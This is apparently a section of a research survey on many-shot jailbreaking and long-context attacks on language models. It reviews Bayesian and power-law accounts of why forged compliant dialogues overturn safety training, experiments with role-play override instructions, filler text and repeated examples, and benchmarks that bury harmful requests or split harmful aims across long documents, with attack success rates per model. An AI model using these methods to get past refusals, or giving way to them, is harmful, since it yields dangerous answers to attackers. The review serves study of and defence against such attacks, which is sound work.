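All these curves are averages over many requests, and an average can follow a law that no single request follows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a clear case of this in attacks that try variations of the same request until one works. If each attempt has a fixed chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. It did for each of the 159 harmful requests they examined, but the average over all the requests followed a power law on most models, because a small group of requests with tiny chances of success slowed its decline.

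On Llama 3 8B, every request eventually succeeded and the power law did not appear. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a related limit for repeated attempts, in which the average over any finite set of requests changes from a power law to an exponential once the most resistant request dominates it.

These results show that a smooth average is weak evidence about individual requests. They don't show that the many-shot power law is an illusion, because repeated attempts are different from examples in a prompt. The way Anil and colleagues measured the NLL also makes the curve smoother. One pass through a long dialogue gives the probability of every answer in it, given the exchanges before it, so a single dialogue provides points for many numbers of examples. This is efficient, and they say it reduces random variation but adds some bias. It also means that neighboring points on the curve are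 not independent measurements.

A second invented example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose two requests both have C = 8 and K = 0, but α is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The first reaches the danger level of NLL = 1 after 8 examples and the second after 4,096. Their average NLL reaches 1 after about 270 examples. A developer who relied on the average would expect the model to be safe with 100 examples, even though the first request would get harmful answers from 8 examples onward.

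## Why in-context learning can outweigh post-training

The power law describes how fast harmful answers become more likely as examples accumulate, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred examples can undo training that makes a model refuse almost every harmful request. One explanation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. On this account, a model learns many kinds of behavior from its pretraining text, including both refusing and answering harmful requests. Post-training makes the compliant behavior very improbable at the start of a conversation but doesn't remove it. Each example of compliance is evidence for that behavior, and enough evidence can overcome any starting probability above zero.

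### Prior odds and evidence

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of the harmful behavior divided by the probability of the safe behavior. After n examples,

posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

The prior odds apply before the model has read any examples, and the posterior odds apply afterwards. Each example is r times more probable under the harmful behavior than under the safe one.

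If the prior odds are one in a million and r is 2, then 20 examples bring the odds to roughly even, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If further safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only about 10 more examples, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

Such a large improvement has so little effect because the prior enters the calculation once, while r multiplies the odds with every example. To raise the number of examples needed from 20 to 40 through the prior alone, training would have to push the odds down to one in a trillion. Lowering r from 2 to about 1.4 would do the same. If r were 1, the examples would provide no evidence, and no number of them would be enough.

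### Why a behavior that remains can return

A year before the many-shot experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a mixture:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The original paper uses α for this weight, but here α is the exponent in the power law. Every sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ.

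If w is above zero, the theorem proves that some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence. It corresponds to the natural logarithm of r when the prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋. If w is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Reducing w by a factor of 1,000 raises this to 4.9 sentences.

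Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to some common protections. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the length of the harmful prompt needed, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. Generating many answers and returning only the best one adds much less. With β at 5, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds 1.4 sentences to the harmful prompt needed.

In a real conversation, an aligned model will probably refuse at first, and each refusal adds evidence for the safe behavior to the context, so the user must supply more text to offset it. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this problem because a forged dialogue need not contain any refusals.

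How much the theorem implies for real models depends on its assumptions. One can always divide a model into two parts by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups. The more demanding assumption is that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt is. If they became more alike as the prompt grew, each new sentence would carry less evidence. The researchers show that the theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks more slowly than 1/n, because the total still grows without limit. If it shrank faster than 1/n, the total would have a ceiling, and a model with a low enough w could withstand a prompt of any length.

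The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. One bad sentence is much less than a page of working instructions, and a longer unit of text would change the values of w and β. The proof is about a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out protection by a separate filter. It also doesn't apply to a behavior that training has removed completely (w = 0).

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Because no one can extract the ill-behaved part of a model, they fine-tuned a copy to make disagreeable statements and used it as a stand-in. The original chat model's predictions came to resemble the copy's after it was given about three sentences of the copy's text, close to the number their fitted values implied. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

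Three sentences is far fewer than the hundred or more examples that Claude 2.0 needed for many malicious requests. But the behavior in this test was milder, and text from a specially tuned copy probably gives much more evidence per sentence than example dialogues from another source.

The same test on the pretrained version of the model gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that reinforcement learning lowers the weight of a bad behavior but also makes the behavior easier to tell apart. This is plausible because a compliant answer is stronger evidence of the bad behavior if the normal assistant almost never gives one. With invented numbers, training might raise ln(1/w) from 7 to 14 but also raise β from 1 to 5. The ratio of ln(1/w) to β, which mostly determines how long a prompt must be to overturn the model's behavior, would then fall from 7 sentences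 to 2.8, making the safer-looking model easier to overturn. Wolf and colleagues tested the conjecture on only two behaviors and leave it as an open question.

### A law with a prior in it

Arora and colleagues put the idea into a form that researchers can fit to measurements. Their Bayesian law, one of the four curves they compared, gives the probability p of the next example's answer after n examples:

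p(n) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn)]

The plus sign marks the behavior that the examples show, which in a jailbreak is the harmful one. The terms are:

- **ρ⁺ and ρ⁻**, the prior probabilities of that behavior and of the alternatives.
- **P⁺**, the probability of an example under the behavior it comes from.
- **P⁻**, the probability of the same example under the alternatives.
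- **K**, the efficiency, or how much each example counts. If K is 0.1, ten examples do the work of one ideal example. It has nothing to do with the K in the power law, which is the floor of the NLL.

The factor r is then (P⁺/P⁻)^K. Suppose that P⁺ is 0.5, P⁻ is 0.0005 and K is 0.1, which makes r almost exactly 2. The law gives these probabilities for the harmful answer:

| Examples | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion |
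|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |

Lowering the prior moves the whole curve ten examples to the right but doesn't change its ceiling, P⁺. Training that lowered P⁺ or K would instead change the ceiling or the steepness, respectively, so we could in principle use the fitted terms to infer what a round of training did.

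The derivation treats all examples as identical, although real ones differ in wording and in how much they reveal. The practical version also assigns a single P⁻ to all the alternatives to limit the number of adjustable terms.

### What training changed in small models

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial text for which they knew the true prior. They trained small models from scratch on text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that generate tokens while moving between unseen states. Each process supplied the same amount of text, so the true prior was uniform. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, and the fitted K rose with example length, as expected if longer examples carry more information.

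They then imitated safety training by favoring one process and testing whether examples could bring back the other four. Supervised fine-tuning on the favored process shifted the prior abruptly toward it once the amount of training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Small amounts of tuning moved the prior strongly and left the per-example probabilities mostly unchanged, but large amounts also lowered those probabilities for the suppressed processes. The heaviest tuning used as much text as five passes over the pretraining data, far more than safety training normally involves.

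The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Besides shifting the prior, this changed the per-example probabilities of every process, including the favored one, whose probability fell. As this training continued, all four curves fit the models less well. The claim that training changes only the prior therefore holds best for light supervised tuning.

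The Bayesian law predicted a curve from its first 5% better than the power law did, with an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621, but this lead depended on how Arora and colleagues simplified the Bayesian law. A version that grouped the unknown probabilities differently had an error of 0.0603, barely better than the power law. The full version, without grouping, had an error of 0.1820, worse than all the other curves, probably because it had about twice as many terms to fit. When the researchers fitted the first 10% instead, the plain power law predicted better than the Bayesian law on the models with 8, 12 and 16 layers. The advantage in prediction is therefore weak evidence that the models work in a Bayesian way.

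### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

The most direct evidence about real safety training comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in a pretrained version (Base) and a post-trained version (Instruct). Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to both. Instruct had a lower prior for the harmful requests and for three undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, the posterior for these behaviors rose until it leveled off near its maximum in both models. They conclude that post-training made harmful behavior less likely at the outset but no harder to learn from examples, perhaps because post-training uses so much less computing than pretraining.

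The fitted values complicate this conclusion. On the three personality traits, K was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in Instruct than in Base, so each example counted for less. On harmful requests, K was 2.3 times higher in Instruct (0.035 versus 0.015). Since r also depends on P⁺ and P⁻, K alone cannot show which version learns harmful behavior faster, but post-training clearly changed more than the prior.

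P⁺ for harmful requests also fell, from 0.85 in Base to 0.39 in Instruct. Taken literally, this means post-training lowered the ceiling, which a change of prior cannot do. But the measurement covered only one fixed agreeable opening phrase, so Instruct may comply just as often and begin its answers differently. The Base model's performance also degraded in long prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

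### Harmless examples as opposing evidence

If harmful examples raise the odds, examples of good behavior should lower them. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* builds this into the formula. For a prompt with h harmful and b benign examples,

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + h × a − b × c

where a is the average evidence from a harmful example and c the average evidence from a benign one. The paper's tests covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

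Its measurements show the effect of benign examples by comparing prompts that contain four harmful examples with prompts that contain four harmful and four benign ones. Adding the benign examples lowered the attack success rate in all 21 combinations of model and attack type, by between under 1 point and 11 points, with an average of about 5. On GPT-5.4 with text attacks, the four harmful examples raised the rate from 10.8% to 29.2%, and adding the four benign ones lowered it only to 28.6%. Benign examples do count as opposing evidence, but in these tests they were much weaker than harmful ones.

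The formula also corrects for redundancy by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar examples, because two harmful examples on the same subject give the model less evidence than two on different subjects. In prompts with eight harmful examples, the success rate of text attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when all the examples came from one category of harm to 42% when they came from eight. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that varied examples work better on requests about a new topic. However, the correction as written cannot hold for long prompts. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, so with a fixed penalty per pair, the formula would eventually predict that adding harmful examples makes the model safer.

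*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tested the account's predictions by fitting an S-shaped curve to some of the measurements and using it to predict the others. The curve's inputs were the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, the strength of the attack and the number of categories. The average error was 3.1 percentage points. This is accurate, but an ordinary statistical model with the same inputs would have the same form, whether or not the language model does anything Bayesian. More specific support comes from a test of one model's internal activations, which two modes described better than one, three or four.

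The prompts contained at most 12 examples. The researchers also altered the final requests to make them harder to refuse, so the attacks already succeeded 11% to 42% of the time with no examples. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether hundreds of examples can overcome a very low prior.

### How well the explanation fits

In Anil and colleagues' results for Claude 2.0 in the deception category, each added example raised the odds of a harmful answer by a smaller factor as the number of examples grew. The factor was about 1.23 per example between 8 and 16 examples, 1.03 between 32 and 64, and 1.01 between 128 and 205. The simplest version of the Bayesian account assumes that this factor stays constant. The first figure depends on a handful of successful attacks and is very uncertain, but the fall is too large to be only noise.

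Later examples may carry less evidence because they repeat what earlier ones have shown. The relaxed version of Wolf and colleagues' theorem allows for this by letting total evidence grow as the number of examples raised to a power below 1. The S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personality questions has the same form. The apparent decline could also come from averaging over requests with different priors, which can flatten the average curve even if the odds for each request grow by a constant factor with each example. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate curves for individual requests, over hundreds of examples.

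Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because curves with no Bayesian basis fit real models just as well. They add that earlier proofs of Bayesian learning rely on toy models much simpler than natural language. They claim only that the Bayesian account is compatible with how real models behave.

The practical lesson requires only that evidence from examples keeps adding up and that training mainly lowers the starting odds of failure. Then more training of the same kind delays the failure by a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which it lowers those odds. Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning reduced the effect of each further example, which suggests that training can sometimes also lower r, the evidence each example adds.

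The account can also be tested with neutral filler. Text that is equally probable under the harmful and the safe behavior has an r of 1, so adding pages of it to a prompt should leave the odds unchanged. If filler alone weakens refusals, accumulating evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

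## The case that length alone weakens refusals

Kim and colleagues built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from harmful examples, harmless examples, essays or meaningless text, and measured how often models then complied with a harmful request. Almost every kind of text increased compliance for some model at some length, which supports their view that length matters more than content.

### The set-up

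Each prompt had an opening instruction, then the filler, then one harmful request. The main tests covered six open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion.

The researchers first tested candidate requests on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o with a plain instruction and no filler. They dropped every request that got an answer, which left 50. Any compliance in the main tests therefore came from something they had added to the prompt.

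Each experiment ran five times with the examples in a different order, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In a check on 500 samples, it identified harmful answers with 96% accuracy. However, GPT-4o was instructed mainly to judge whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so an answer that rambled without refusing might have counted as a success. With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and repeating the same requests in five runs does not reduce it.

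The opening instruction came in three versions. The plain version asked the model to be a helpful chatbot. The role-play version told it that its usual restrictions no longer applied. The third was a publicly available jailbreak that forbids refusals.

### Three phases

If harmful examples only add evidence for compliance, the attack success rate should never fall as their number grows. With the role-play instruction, the rate fell over long stretches. The table gives the success rates with harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, so 512 of them fill the 128,000-token context. The last column gives the rate for the same full context with the plain instruction.

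| Model | No examples | 2 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 512, plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 49% | 0% | 4% | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 36% | 8% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 26% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 70% | 57% | 3% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 87% | 92% |

Kim and colleagues describe three phases as the prompt grows. Models are vulnerable to the attack at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then recover, and the attack becomes more effective again near the maximum length.

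Llama 3.1 70B went through all three phases, but most of the other models did not. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B never rebounded. Qwen 2.5 7B had only a small early peak, 21% with a single example, and then a very large rebound. Kim and colleagues suggest that the phases come from the models' architecture, but that can't be the whole reason, because the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 share a design and behave very differently at full length.

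The many-shot explanation does not predict the recovery, but it could still be right that examples make harmful answers more likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as examples accumulated, while the success rate stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the NLL, which tends to fall in any long context. The same pattern would also be expected if harmful answers were becoming more likely but were still too rare to appear.

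### What the opening instruction contributes

The early weakness depends on an adversarial instruction. With the plain instruction, no model complied with more than 2% of requests at any point up to 64 examples. Length may therefore have amplified the role-play instruction instead of weakening refusals by itself.

The recovery in refusals could also come from the jailbreak instruction. With the public jailbreak, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 87% of requests when there was no filler and 2% after 32 harmful examples. Qwen 2.5 7B's compliance fell from 97% to zero after 64 examples, then returned to 97% with 512. The jailbreak worked best close to the request and became less effective as text accumulated between them. On this reading, the models refused more in the middle phase because the instruction weakened, not because their safety training became stronger.

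The rebound also occurs without an adversarial instruction. With the plain instruction, 512 harmful examples brought the attack success rate to 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 22% on Qwen 2.5 14B. But the filler consisted of harmful dialogues, so in-context learning can explain these results just as well as length can.

A clean test of length would combine the plain instruction with harmless filler, but Kim and colleagues did not report one. They switched to the role-play instruction for all their filler comparisons because it showed the three phases most clearly. These comparisons therefore show the effect of filler when the prompt also contains an adversarial instruction.

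### The same length, different numbers of examples

To separate the number of examples from the number of tokens, Kim and colleagues prepared harmful examples of about 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens. Filling the context took 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, respectively.

At full length, the number made little difference on Llama 3.1 70B, where the attack succeeded on 88%, 85% and 80% of requests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 92%, 87% and 64%. Llama 3.1 8B did not comply with any request in any of the three cases.

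The number of examples did not determine the success rate. On Llama 3.1 70B, attacks with 128 examples succeeded 88% of the time when the examples were long enough to fill the context, 4% when they took up 32,000 tokens and 68% when they took up 8,000.

Length did not determine attack success either, except near the limit. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the long, medium and short examples gave success rates of 6%, 2% and 68% on the same model. Kim and colleagues interpret such gaps as the result of example density shifting the point where the attack starts to weaken. The gaps are still too large for length to be a good predictor in the middle of the range.

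The researchers also built sets of examples that each covered one harmful topic. They found no consistent advantage for any topic or for a mixture, contrary to the 2024 finding that varied examples work better. But topic mattered on Llama 3.1 70B, where the rate at full length ranged from 43% with examples about discrimination to 100% with examples about crime.

### Harmless, meaningless and repeated filler

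The next table shows how different fillers affected Llama 3.1 70B, with the role-play instruction throughout. Without filler, the model complied with 2% to 3% of the requests.

| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 29% | 2% | 68% |
| Harmless examples | 90% | 1% | 33% |
| Essays | 21% | 47% | 15% |
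| Meaningless text as questions and answers | 61% | 0% | 76% |
| Meaningless text as prose | 47% | 28% | 95% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 19% | 5% | 79% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 52% | 32% | 85% |

In short prompts, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals far more than harmful ones did. Kim and colleagues infer that the examples teach the model a general habit of answering whatever comes next, rather than teaching it to be harmful. If so, filters that look for harmful examples and safety training that uses only harmful examples would both miss much of the problem.

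The order reverses at full length, where harmful examples were the most effective, followed by the mixture and then harmless examples, as in-context learning predicts. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples were more effective on Llama models at every length, but their figures for Llama 3.1 70B show that harmful examples were more effective from 128 examples onward.

The success rate peaked later with prose as filler than with examples. With essays by the investor Paul Graham, it reached 91% on Llama 3.1 70B at about 8,000 tokens, then fell to 15% without rebounding. The researchers suggest that the peak depends on the number of question-and-answer exchanges in the context, and that prose is the extreme case because it contains so few.

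The meaningless text was Lorem Ipsum, scrambled Latin used as placeholder text. It contains no example of an assistant complying, so on the Bayesian account it should leave the odds of compliance roughly unchanged. Yet at full length it produced the highest rate in the table, 95%. This is the paper's best evidence for an effect of length.

The effect of repetition is also hard to explain as accumulating evidence, since a second copy of an example adds little information. A single harmless example, repeated until it filled the context, did about as well as 512 different harmful ones. These averages are less reliable than the others because the five runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 points for the harmless example and 26 for the harmful one.

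Results from other models support the length explanation less. With any of these fillers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with at most 5% of the requests at full length. Qwen 2.5 72B complied with at most 29% at any length in these comparisons, which also goes against the researchers' suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable. With its safety filters turned off, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's commercial model, complied with 31% after 512 harmful examples. It complied with 3% after one harmless example repeated 512 times, lower than the 13% without any filler.

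The rebound also occurs near the context limit, which Arora and colleagues left out of their own study because many models got worse there. Since GPT-4o graded answers mainly on whether they accepted or rejected the request, some of the "successes" near the limit might be incoherent answers that didn't include a refusal. Results from the middle of the window don't have this problem, but most models refused nearly everything there.

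### Before and after post-training

Kim and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pair to which Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law. In the pretrained version, harmful examples made harmful answers more common and harmless ones did not, as expected from in-context learning.

Instruction tuning reversed the pattern, making the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. With eight examples and the role-play instruction, the tuned model complied with 22% of requests after harmless examples and none after harmful ones.

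Kim and colleagues infer that current safety training may trade one weakness for another, and they call for research into this possible tradeoff. They note that Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. The model may have learned to treat a series of harmful dialogues, but not harmless ones, as a warning sign. That would explain why harmless filler did better in short prompts, but the study didn't test this explanation.

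The comparison is limited to one small model. Also, a pretrained model has not learned to refuse, so its low rate after harmless examples may mean that it often failed to produce a proper answer, not that it declined.

### Filler with no adversarial instruction

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, came closer to testing the effect of length alone. They padded 80 HarmBench requests with harmless text on the same general subject, and their prompts contained neither examples of compliance nor an instruction to drop restrictions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request.

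| Model | Success rate without filler | Success rate with long filler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The increase for Gemini is about five requests out of 80, which could be chance. The increases for Llama and Qwen are much larger. Mistral refused less often as the context grew, but its success rate fell slightly, which suggests that it tried to comply but could not produce a useful answer.

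Shah and colleagues conclude that length is a primary cause of weakened refusals, even when the context is entirely harmless. But in their control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated web-page code raised the attack success rate much less than on-topic text of the same length. Length therefore seems to matter mostly when the added text is related to the request.

Some researchers suspect that relevant text draws a model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model largely ignores irrelevant text. The pattern may be different for guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that random filler hurt their detection more than on-topic filler did.

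### Newer models

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, a harmful request wrapped in a known jailbreak. They placed varying amounts of unrelated text before it, up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book on the history of the horse. The jailbreak stayed next to the request, so the filler could not weaken it by separating the two.

The model resisted 44.8% of the attacks with no filler and 52.5% with 8,192 tokens of filler. Resistance then fell to 50.6% at 16,384 tokens, 45.9% at 32,768 and 35.9% at 65,536. Moderate filler, if anything, increased resistance, and only the longest prompts brought it clearly below its peak.

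Resistance fell by about 9 points between no filler and the longest prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja chose this jailbreak because the others they considered were more sensitive to filler, which made defenses hard to compare. The effect of length on those attacks may have been larger, but they don't report the figures.

The same experiment supports the idea that instructions have less effect with distance. A system prompt telling the model to behave safely worked well in short contexts. As the filler between it and the attack grew, its benefit shrank, and eventually the model did worse with the prompt than without it. If a protective instruction weakens with distance, the adversarial instructions in Kim and colleagues' prompts could too, which would produce their middle phase.

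Stronger models seem to refuse explicit harmful requests more reliably in long contexts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that 15 leading models generally still refused such requests. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested AI agents with long contexts, refusal patterns differed from model to model.

A longer context can make a model more likely to refuse or more likely to comply, depending on the request. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports results on harmless questions that rest on a false premise. Claude Haiku declined none of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% with 512,000 tokens.

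## Harmful requests buried in long documents

In most of the experiments on length, the extra text was filler unrelated to the user's purpose. In ordinary use, a long prompt usually contains something the user wants the model to work on, such as a report or a set of web pages. Such a prompt can lead to a harmful answer even without invented examples of a compliant assistant. A user may openly make a harmful request and surround it with long, mostly ordinary text. The request may be innocent, but the document may contain dangerous advice or false claims that the model passes on. Or a harmful aim may emerge only when the model combines pieces scattered through the text.

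### Open requests attached to a related document

The 2025 benchmark *LongSafety* has 1,543 test cases, each pairing a document with a harmful instruction. 46 crowd workers searched the web for safety-related keywords and collected English documents of more than 3,000 words for it. The average context is 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens. Most documents are ordinary material on a sensitive subject, such as news reports, encyclopedia articles and research papers. For each document, a worker wrote three instructions without jailbreak wording that might draw an unsafe answer, and the researchers kept the one most likely to draw one.

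The cases cover seven categories of harm (toxic content, biased opinions, physical and mental harm, illegal activities, unethical activities, privacy and property, and sensitive topics) and six types of task (answering questions, writing, brainstorming, summarizing, rewriting and role-play). The categories are broad enough to include both a request for ways to take part in the cocaine trade and a request to rewrite an article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to claim that all wars are just. Many people would not call an answer to the second request unsafe.

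Each of 16 models answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, the models also answered each instruction once with no document. The table shows eight of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | Safe without the document | Safe in both positions with the document | Highest possible average of the two positions |
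|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 56.2% |

Only the two Claude models were safe in more than 55% of cases with the document. But the first two columns are not directly comparable, because a model has two chances to fail with the document and only one without it. A model that failed at random on 30% of its answers would give two safe answers in only 49% of cases.

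The last column, which is not in the paper, allows for this by assuming that in every failed case only one of the two answers was unsafe. This gives the highest average consistent with the published rate. Even on this assumption, ten of the 16 models were less safe with the document, though Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two Gemini models were only about a point worse. For the other six, including Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, these figures alone can't establish a decline.

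Llama 3.1 8B declined most clearly, losing at least 17 points. It was the second safest of the eight open models without documents but the second least safe with them. Safety on short prompts therefore poorly predicted safety on long ones.

Safety also varied by type of task. Across all the models, 46.3% of question-answering cases were safe, compared with less than 30% of cases that involved writing, brainstorming, summarizing or rewriting. Safety tests that consist mainly of questions would miss much of this weakness.

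Judging the answers was also difficult, because an answer that repeats attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them can look unsafe to a judge that hasn't read the document. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini list the risks in the instruction, summarize the document and then give a verdict. This method was 92% accurate on their human-labeled test set, compared with 86% when the same model judged in a single step and 84% for Llama Guard 3, a guardrail classifier from Meta.

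### Relevance, length and position

The researchers also tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models on 400 of the cases with no added context, random words, a document about a different type of harm, or the original document. The three added texts were equally long. All four models were least safe with the original document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The type of text made little difference to the Llama models, which suggests that length mattered more for them, but it made a larger difference to the GPT-4o models.

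The researchers also varied the length of the context. They took 200 documents of more than 8,000 words, split them into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini score each paragraph's relevance to the harmful subject. They then built contexts of increasing length, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

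The most relevant paragraphs came first, so longer contexts were less relevant on average. The steady decline in the Llama models therefore probably reflects length. For the GPT-4o models, a page of related text caused nearly all of the decline, so context length had little effect.

The researchers suggest that a related document leads a model to use harmful knowledge it already has. In one selected example, GPT-4o mini refused an instruction on its own but listed cyberattack methods when the instruction came with a document, although the document described none of them. It's also possible that a research paper about a crime makes a question about that crime look like legitimate study.

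In two other selected cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complied when the instruction came before the document and answered safely when it came after. Shah and colleagues found that harmless on-topic filler lowered refusals, and their more systematic tests showed that a harmful request is more likely to succeed before the filler than after it. Kim and colleagues, like Lowet and Kurzeja, always put the harmful request after the filler, so both sets of results may understate how much harmless text can weaken refusals.

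### Documents that contain the harm

An assistant that summarizes search results or company files will sometimes read something false or dangerous that the user never asked about. *LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how models handle such material, using about 1,200 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, with an average length of 41,889 words. In some tasks, the model must answer questions about one or more harmful statements inserted into unrelated text. In another, it must give advice after reading a document that recommends an improper way to reach a legitimate goal. A few tasks use an entire crime novel as the context.

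In the task with a single inserted statement, the answer options are to invent an answer, say that the document contains nothing relevant, repeat the harmful statement, or point out the statement and explain why it is wrong. Only the last option counts as a safe response, but the last two both count as "harm awareness", which is a generous label for merely repeating a harmful claim.

Llama 3.1 8B recognized the harm in 63% of questions and gave the safe response in 43%. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71% and 51%. Both models missed the harmful content in about a third of the questions, and in another fifth they found it but chose an unsafe answer. Better reading of long documents would mainly reduce the cases where models miss the harmful content.

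Huang and colleagues also compared the models' ranking on their benchmark with a ranking on short prompts by Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from first to sixth, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from seventh to third. This supports the *LongSafety* finding that safety on short prompts does not predict safety on long ones. However, multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognizes a safe answer, and a model that does might still write something harmful when it answers freely.

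### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

*LongSafety* states the harmful request outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, from February 2026, tested whether models also refuse when they must infer the harmful aim. The researchers presented each of 100 harmful requests from a public test set in several forms. In the explicit form, the whole request appeared somewhere in the context. In the others, two, three or four partial statements together implied the same aim. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. The statements stood alone or were scattered through books of about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

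The table shows the percentage of answers that the study counted as safe. The "inferred" columns average the three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Explicit, no filler | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
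| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

Most models resisted explicit requests even in long contexts, though Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. Splitting the request lowered the average by 45 points before the researchers added any filler. Filler lowered it by another 13 points, almost all within the first 16,000 tokens. Having to infer the aim was therefore a much larger problem than length. Qwen3-Next did better with filler than without it. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test on three models with all 520 requests in the set.

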